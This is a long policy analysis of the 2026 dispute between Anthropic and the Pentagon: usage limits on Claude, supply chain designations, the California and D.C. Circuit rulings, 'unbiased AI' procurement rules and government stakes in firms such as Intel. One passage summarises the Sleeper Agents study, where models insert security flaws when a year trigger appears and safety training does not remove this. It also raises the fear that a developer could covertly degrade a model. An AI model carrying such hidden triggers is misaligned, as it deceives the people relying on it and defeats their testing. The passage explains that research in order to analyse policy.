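OpenAI may have to change its monitoring. On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their missions depend on. A classifier that blocks requests would seem to prevent use in this way. The memorandum mentions federal "knowledge and approval," but it is unclear whether approval could permit a block or only a modification to the model. OpenAI might comply by flagging requests without blocking them, but then it could not stop the misuse it recorded.

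The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see this directive as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The directive gives every other supplier a reason not to ask for similar limits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, says the memorandum seeks to compel AI companies to comply with administration policy.

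### Who should decide

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected officials, unlike chief executives, answer for wars. Nobody outside Anthropic can vote on its usage policy, whereas voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funds and a court-martial can try an officer who breaks the law.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He says a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." The institute argues that even a supplier that isn't hostile can create a danger, because uncertainty about access can itself disrupt an operation. O’Neill (2026), announcing the institute's court brief in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, stressed that private companies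 should not dictate the terms of war.

With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could face eight sets of rules, each with its own definition of "mass" surveillance. Officers might have to interpret these rules quickly, using facts too secret to share with the companies that wrote the rules.

The word "veto" nevertheless overstates Anthropic's power. The company could not see or stop the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, and both Anthropic and the judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The objection applies better to OpenAI's live classifiers, yet the Pentagon accepted those. Anthropic could only complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model. Those options give it real leverage over a customer with few alternatives, but most suppliers have them.

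Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails, because it trained Claude and studied its mistakes. Generals did neither, though they know far more about war. A developer's warning about autonomous weapons can be like an engineer's warning that a crane cannot lift a tank, which does not interfere with military command.

Its argument about surveillance depends on gaps in the law, which the ACLU and CDT describe. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to use legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, when they demand certain data from communications companies. The Act does not cover purchases from data brokers, which few people were thinking about in 1986. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called that decision "narrow" and maintains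 it does not address data purchases.

An agency may therefore be able to buy records of the movements of thousands of phones without a warrant. The records may carry no names, but AI can match them with other data to work out who owns each phone. Agencies once needed dozens of analysts and weeks of work to sort through datasets like this, so the shortage of analysts protected people's privacy even where the law did not. AI removes that protection even if the law stays the same.

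Agencies have also stretched the law in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of virtually every American phone call under a statute that covered only "relevant" records. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses may be agreeing to uses based on a legal interpretation it has never seen.

Anthropic's expertise supports its limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. The company can measure how often Claude misidentifies a target, but it has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. A limit based on reliability should end once the model passes suitable tests. A company's principles are also a fragile protection for the public, since a new chief executive could drop them.

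That is the main reason for wanting Congress to set the limits. A statute would apply to every supplier and automatically narrow every contract that allows "any lawful use." In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance. It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a broader proposal to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, passed the House in 2024 but never received a Senate vote.

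Any limits Congress sets on how the government may use a model it has bought would most likely come through the annual defence authorisation bill, because Congress passes one nearly every year. However, the additions to the bill discussed at the Nvidia hearing concerned chip exports. The act for fiscal 2025 required reports on lethal autonomous weapons but did not ban them.

Congress is the right body to decide how much surveillance to allow, even though it is slow and a president who wants freedom of action can veto its bills. Trump's June memorandum bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," which adds little to existing law. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying lip service to civil liberties. Developers have a stronger claim to set temporary limits on tasks that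 their models cannot yet do reliably, preferably backed by test results that the Pentagon can check.

### Buying rules that shape a model's answers

The administration objects to suppliers limiting how agencies use models, but it also sets conditions on how suppliers train them. In July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles." One is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, under which developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

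The order responded to a real problem. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after the model depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse. An agency that asks a model for historical facts should not get the developer's social preferences instead, whatever those preferences are.

In December 2025 the White House budget office explained how to apply the order in memo M-26-04. Suppliers must give agencies basic documents:

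- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and limits, often called a model card;
- guidance for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as test results and details of the hidden instructions that steer a model's answers. The order discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and are its developer's most valuable secret. If a supplier breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

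The Pentagon has its own version. Hegseth's January memo ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and made them a primary criterion for buying models. The benchmarks could also influence how developers train their commercial models, if they don't want to maintain a separate model for the government.

The GSA took longer to settle its contract clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* points out that the draft did not define that phrase. According to LexBlog, the clause would also have overridden a supplier's commercial licence terms, so a developer's usage policy might have had little effect even in civilian agencies.

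Companies objected to the licence, the clause's broad scope and a ban on foreign components that extended to open-source data and research. GSA postponed the clause and published a substantially revised version, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) recounts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* lists the main terms of the revision:

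- suppliers may not train language models on government data;
- they must "maximize" the use of models from American companies;
- they must ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" according to the unbiased AI principles;
- the clause exempts models that are incidental to a purchase or part of common commercial products.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to GSA's revised AI clause in August, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI and its unbiased AI principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA incorporated some of the public comments and issued the clause around 1 October. It did so as a "deviation," which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo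 to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

Suppliers have good reason to worry about the neutrality requirement. A company can document its training and publish test results, but there is no agreed test for ideological neutrality across every subject an agency might ask about. The order's neutrality standard is itself political, since it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas." An agency that dislikes a supplier could probably find an answer from its model to complain about. The documents that M-26-04 requires are more useful, since buyers of any political persuasion would benefit from knowing how a developer tested its model.

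### A checklist for judging a usage clause

- Find the contract wording. A company's blog post or a list of red lines may promise more than the contract does.
- Cross out every phrase such as "as required by law" along with the limit that depends on it. Whatever remains is what the supplier has added to the law.
- Check whether the clause fixes the law and policy at a certain date. If it doesn't, the government may be able to loosen the limit by rewriting its own policy.
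- Look for "intentional," "deliberate" and "unconstrained." Each leaves room for an agency to do something similar and describe it differently.
- See whether the clause defines "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon," and whether it covers data bought from brokers.
- Identify which agencies, contractors and resellers the limit covers. A ban that applies to one office may not apply to the intelligence agency next door.
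- Find out who can detect a breach. The supplier, an inspector general or another independent body needs access to usage records, even if the details stay classified.
- Establish who can change the model or turn off its monitoring, and whether the other side has to agree.
- Read the procedure for urgent exceptions. It should name an official who can decide quickly and require a later review, so that nobody has to phone the supplier during an operation.
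- Check what the supplier can do about a breach. A right to end the contract is worth less if the government can punish the supplier for using it.
- Look for other documents that take precedence, such as a standard purchasing clause or a presidential memorandum.

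## Excluding or compelling a supplier

When Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause in February 2026, the administration tried to cut it off from every federal agency and from every company that sells to the military, although the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Claude. The administration also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the government's terms. Anthropic sued twice, winning in California and losing in Washington.

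### The options, mildest first

A government that cannot agree terms with a supplier has six main options under American law.

| Option | Legal test | Procedure | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the contract lapse | None, apart from constitutional limits | None | One contract |
| Terminate the contract | The government's interest, or the supplier's failure to perform | Written notice, and usually payment for work already done | One contract |
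| Debar the firm | Fraud, a serious breach or other evidence that the firm is not a responsible supplier | Notice and a chance to respond, usually within 30 days | New contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years |
| Designate it under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A risk assessment, a written finding that milder measures will not work, and notice to Congress | Pentagon purchases for national security systems, including subcontracts |
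| Exclude it under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | A risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate information technology | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the case is urgent, then a written finding and notice to Congress | The purchases that one agency head specifies, including subcontracts |
| Compel it under the Defense Production Act | The president considers the order necessary or appropriate for national defence | A priority order, which the supplier can reject on limited grounds | The goods or services ordered |

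An agency that lets a contract lapse does not normally have to explain why, but its motive can affect whether the decision is lawful. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas rubbish haulier lost his county contract after criticising the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection of free speech covers government contractors, although judges must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a buyer.

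Debarment is much harsher because it applies across the executive branch. Under federal rules, officials may use it only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment." It also has exceptions. For example, a debarred firm can still sell off-the-shelf products to a government contractor.

Congress wrote the two supply chain statutes to address hidden tampering, such as secret code in a router that copies messages to a foreign spy agency. Section 3252, from 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems, which broadly include any information system used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon (Mayer Brown, 2026). The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court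 in Washington, within 60 days of the notice, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Wilful refusal is punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2020 Trump used the act to order General Motors to make ventilators.

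Using the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's restrictions would have been harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were established terms. The government could have replied that Anthropic's terms were negotiable, since it had already relaxed others for the Pentagon. An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have looked more like a demand for a product Anthropic did not supply. No court ruled on these questions, because the Pentagon never carried out the threat.

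### From the ultimatum to the designations

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act. This account comes from an Anthropic executive who attended the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in August that the government did not dispute it.

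Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, that ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from selling computing power to Anthropic.

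Agencies acted within hours. The GSA removed Claude from its shared testing platform, and State Department officials told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude that Saturday.

The formal justification came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and its negotiator with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth made determinations under both supply chain statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of their contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on 5 March.

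Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, and its other claims belonged in an ordinary trial court. The dates below come from the California order and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the D.C. Circuit |
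| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California blocks the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation while the case proceeds |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the section 4713 exclusion but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

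The spring rulings left the company partly excluded. MeriTalk reported that civilian agencies could use Claude again, but contractors still could not use it on defence contracts. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, so the two rulings could coexist.

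Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, though, and appeals courts rarely grant such requests. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, may also rule on the dispute. The government appealed the March injunction there, and both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

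### What the California judge found

Lin's central finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. On the government's reasons, Lin relied on both the social media posts and Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

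The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the two bans had been in force throughout the two years in which the Pentagon used Claude, praised it and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Nobody in the government had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

The timing is less conclusive than Lin suggests, because Amodei refused the terms and made his public criticism in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum also supports the government on this point, since he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the terms and apparently would have dropped the threat if it had accepted them. Lin's better evidence is the severity of the response. A refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a defence contractor should have to stop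 using it for unrelated work.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It had labelled the company a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work, harms that normally require notice and a chance to respond first. Lin cited an August decision by the D.C. Circuit, which held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company.

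Notice would have mattered in practice because Michael's memo contained a basic technical mistake. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," but the company could not reach a model once it was running on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The government's lawyers eventually abandoned Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

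Lin called the record behind the designation "slim." Michael's memo was the only analysis in it. The Pentagon's regulations require its intelligence under secretary to provide the risk assessment, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote this one. He said his office had taken over such assessments after a reorganisation, which may well be true, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulations. Hegseth stated that milder measures were unavailable, but neither his finding nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any such measures.

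The designation might have failed even with a fuller record, because Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts by hostile parties, which are quite different from a company's open argument over contract terms. Congress had tried to restrict court review of decisions under this statute, but Lawfare had argued before her ruling that the restriction does not protect actions the statute never authorised. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic, although it had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

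Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown which limit he had broken. She also ruled for the health department, NASA and three other agencies on one claim, because the evidence did not show that they had made final decisions to drop Claude.

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The two courts applied different statutes. Anthropic stressed in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that section 4713 was a separate authority from the one Lin had considered.

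| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Other measures under challenge | The president's ban and Hegseth's commercial boycott | None |
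| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful |

Section 3252 requires an adversary, a term that poorly describes a company still exchanging polite emails with the Pentagon. Section 4713 has a wider definition, under which the supplier need not be an enemy. A court could reasonably apply it to a developer that quietly trained its own policies into a military model, even if the developer meant well. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were open and contractual, so it was not manipulating anything.

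The judges also read the motive differently. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas began his majority opinion by saying that the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The panel had taken a similar view in its April order, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), on the September ruling, attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech." If that reading is right, the insults in the posts lose most of their legal importance, because a buyer may respond to a refusal of terms even if it also resents the supplier's criticism.

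Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, and said that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a risk the statute covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon's reasons came largely from an under secretary's memo, apparently the one by Michael that Lin had found thin.

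The records may have differed. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and told the court in June that it had received a decision. It then filed a second petition, which the court considered together with the first. The later decision may have given the Pentagon a chance to improve its original explanation, but it could not change what officials had known in March.

The majority showed its interest in unpredictability at the oral argument in May. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said of Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Both comments apply to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's rivals.

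The 2018 law also allows an agency head to exclude a supplier without advance notice in an urgent case and hear from it later. Morse describes the majority as upholding an urgent exclusion. Lin had found no urgency when she applied constitutional requirements to the other statute. Her view on urgency is more persuasive, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the determination.

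Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At oral argument, Law & Crime reported, she had accused Hegseth of "spectacular overreach," surprising even Anthropic's lawyer. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued in her dissent that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. That would be an odd reason to dissent, so the opinion itself is a safer source for her view. Party loyalty does not explain the split very well, because a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed her.

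The California ruling is more convincing about the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which reached well beyond any system that Claude could endanger. The D.C. ruling is better founded than its critics suggest, because it concerned a narrower exclusion under a broader law. But deference to the defence secretary makes most sense when he has used the department's expertise, and the technical mistake in Michael's memo is a reason to doubt that he did.

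### Calling a supplier both essential and dangerous

The weakest point in the government's case is that Hegseth threatened, in the same meeting, both to compel Anthropic as essential to national security and to exclude it as a danger. A government would not force a company it suspected of sabotage to keep supplying it. Lin thought the two threats together showed that nobody really feared sabotage.

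The case for excluding a supplier may be consistent with the case for compelling it. The Defense Production Act requires the president to find only that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence, not that the company is essential. A product can also be dangerous because it is essential. If Claude was deeply embedded in military systems, a supplier that might withdraw it or restrict its use was a serious problem, which the Pentagon could solve by either securing the supply or switching suppliers.

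This defence would hold if the government had feared losing access, but it told the courts it feared a corrupted model. Compelling Anthropic would have made that danger worse, because the same engineers would have trained the next version with a new grievance against their customer. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal is also hard to reconcile with his warning two days earlier about a "hostile party."

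The government's later conduct added to the contradiction. In April Anthropic announced that it would provide its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The agency is part of the Pentagon and handles some of the country's most closely guarded secrets, which weakens any argument the government could make that looking for software flaws is less sensitive than helping to run a war.

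### A supplier that can retrain the model

Anthropic's weakest point is that the Pentagon cannot fully inspect the models it buys. Anthropic could not alter a version of Claude that the Pentagon was already using, but it trained every replacement. The government feared that the company could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect its own moral judgments. The Pentagon would struggle to distinguish a model trained to give poor answers about one type of military operation from a model that was bad at the subject.

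Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before they approve it. Lin accepted this because the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. However, in Anthropic's own study, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer could easily miss such a fault if its tests never included the trigger.

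The Pentagon can refuse an update it does not trust, but it would soon be using inferior technology if it stayed with the old version. A cautious official could therefore reasonably prefer a supplier whose intentions seemed closer to the government's.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, while 15 supported Anthropic. After the California ruling, Thayer agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review merely by invoking national security, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. His argument is more careful than Hegseth's because it does not depend on Anthropic being disloyal.

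Anthropic's ability to retrain Claude is a better argument for replacing the model than for blacklisting the company. Every developer can retrain its models, so the government needed a specific reason to suspect Anthropic. The government's main evidence was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and nobody identified any attempt by Anthropic to interfere.

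### Effects on Anthropic, contractors and rivals

In the clearest recorded loss, a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. Anthropic's own executives reported these facts, but the government did not dispute them.

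The larger figures are predictions. Anthropic's finance chief feared billions of dollars in lost revenue, and the company told Lin that its sales to defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100% if all the measures took effect. It also gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its actual sales rose rapidly that spring.

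Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures in March. She was right that it is weak evidence of what a complete ban would have done. But the section 4713 exclusion remained in force throughout, and Anthropic's sales grew anyway. A company of this size therefore seems able to survive a narrow exclusion from Pentagon work, though a smaller developer with mostly military customers might not.

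Many contractors did not know which parts of their business the orders covered. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In a brief to Lin, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." They said that members were having to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, but the passages Lin quotes do not give the number of firms or the cost. The industry also has an interest in the case, since Google and Amazon, which have both invested in Anthropic, belong to one of the associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

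CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the September ruling had broadened what counts as a supply chain risk and increased contractors' uncertainty. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Doing so would go further than an exclusion from Pentagon work requires, but a cautious contractor may do it anyway, because replacing a chatbot usually costs less than losing a defence contract. The advice shows how a label can have effects beyond its legal limits, though not how many companies followed it.

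The effect on rivals is the hardest to measure, because outsiders will probably never hear about a company that wants to refuse the government's terms but decides not to. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. They are well placed to know, but this is still a prediction. The other large developers accepted lawful-use terms in 2026, but they may never have wanted limits like Anthropic's, so their acceptance does not prove that the punishment frightened them. OpenAI obtained tighter surveillance wording on 2 March, three days after the president's ban, which suggests that a developer could still ask for limits, at least if it had already agreed to the main clause.

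### Telling a security exclusion from a punishment

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. When an agency finds a real security problem, experts normally assess it before a senior official decides what to do. Here, Hegseth announced his decision on a Friday, and Michael wrote the assessment the following Monday. An emergency can justify acting before the paperwork is ready, but an agency that believes it faces one should also stop using the product quickly.

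The scope of an exclusion should match the danger. A fear of corrupted models in military systems could justify removing Claude from those systems and from contractors' work on them, but it cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency also had to stop using Claude. By that standard, the section 4713 exclusion looks much more like a security decision than the president's ban does.

If an agency excludes one supplier for a trait that competing suppliers share, something else probably influenced the choice. OpenAI's live filters gave it more power to interfere with military work than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic.

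It also helps to know who assessed the risk and how that person responded to corrections. An independent engineer has less reason to exaggerate than an official who has just failed to get the contract he wanted. An agency should reconsider an exclusion if its explanation for it turns out to be wrong. An agency that keeps the exclusion and finds a new explanation probably had another reason from the start.

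Finally, the condition for ending an exclusion can indicate its purpose. A security exclusion should end when the supplier fixes the fault or lets outsiders verify that there isn't one. If the supplier can end it by apologising, the government is probably punishing the supplier, and if signing an agreement is enough, the government is using the exclusion as a bargaining tool. In his ultimatum, Hegseth asked Anthropic to sign an agreement that would have given the Pentagon more freedom to use Claude but would not have made a corrupted model any safer.

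## Taking shares, revenue or loan risk in AI firms

The Pentagon's contract gave it little financial leverage over Anthropic, because it made up such a small part of the company's sales. A government that owns part of a company, takes a cut of its revenue or guarantees its debts has a closer tie that usually lasts longer. Since August 2025 Washington has taken shares in Intel and claimed a percentage of Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales to China. By early December 2026 nobody had announced a similar deal with a frontier AI developer, though President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders had all suggested some form of public ownership.

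### What each instrument costs and controls

| Instrument | What the state pays | What it controls | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | Cash, or grants it converts into shares | Votes on directors and major decisions, in proportion to its holding | Everything it paid |
| Non-voting shares | The same, sometimes at a lower price | Almost nothing | Everything it paid |
| Warrant (a right to buy shares later at a fixed price) | Often nothing, as part of a larger deal | Nothing until the state buys the shares | Whatever it paid for the warrant |
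| Golden share (a special share with a veto) | Usually nothing | Named decisions, such as closing a factory | Little money, but it may get the blame for what it blocks |
| Revenue share | No cash, though it may give a permission in return | Nothing directly | The income, if sales stop |
| Loan | The sum it lends | Whatever conditions the contract sets | The unpaid balance |
| Loan guarantee (a promise to repay the lender if the firm cannot) | Nothing at first | Whatever conditions the contract sets | The debt it guaranteed |

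A lender can lose its money if a company fails but earns only interest if the company succeeds. Around 2010 the US Energy Department backed loans to two young companies. Solyndra, which made solar panels, went bankrupt owing about half a billion dollars. Tesla repaid its $465 million early, so the warrants the department had negotiated on Tesla's shares lapsed. The public earned interest but nothing from the later rise in Tesla's share price.

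Chrysler's rescue worked out better. In 1980 the government guaranteed the carmaker's loans and took warrants in return. Chrysler recovered and repaid the $1.2 billion it had borrowed under the guarantee. In 1983 the Treasury sold the warrants for $311 million.

A golden share can give a government a lot of control for no money. Trump obtained one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. It lets the president veto moving the headquarters, for example, or closing some plants early. That September U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company the president would use his veto. U.S. Steel then kept processing steel there.

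### The Intel stake

The Biden administration awarded Intel about $11 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Intel was still waiting for most of the money in August 2025, when Trump called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The two men met on 11 August. Trump said he told Intel, "I think you should pay us 10% of your company," and that Intel agreed (Fortune, 2025).

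Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, sets out the terms of the 22 August agreement. The government promised $8.87 billion, of which $5.695 billion came from the factory grants and $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for national security uses. Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million new shares, about 10% of the company. Intel put the average price at $20.47 a share, compared with a market price of $24.80 on the day of the agreement.

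Trump said the United States had paid nothing for the shares. That is roughly right if the government would have paid the grants anyway. But Intel had to meet conditions to receive them, and the deal released it from most of its obligations under the factory grants. In exchange for the shares, the public gave up some of its assurance that Intel would build what it had promised. Intel got its money sooner, but its existing shareholders now owned a smaller part of the company.

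The government's Intel shares are ordinary voting shares, although an early report in Fortune (2025) described them as non-voting. The contract requires the Commerce Department to vote for the board's candidates and proposals and against anything the board does not recommend. The department can vote freely on a few matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. These terms keep officials out of most company business, but they also give Intel's directors about 10% of the votes against any shareholder who wants to replace them.

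The warrants give Washington influence over whether Intel keeps its factories, the company's biggest strategic choice. Commerce can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. At the early December share price, the government would gain about $9.5 billion from using the warrants, at other shareholders' expense. This gives Intel a strong reason not to sell, even if a sale made commercial sense.

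One little-noticed clause heavily favours the government. Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, where a third party holds them until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. If some payments never arrive, for whatever reason, the government still receives half of the remaining escrowed shares for free, and Intel cancels the rest. If Washington paid none of the $3.175 billion, it would get shares worth about $4.7 billion at the December price.

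| Date | Intel share price | Value of all 433.3 million shares | Paper gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | $24.80 | $10.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 4 December 2026 (midday) | $59.70 | $25.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

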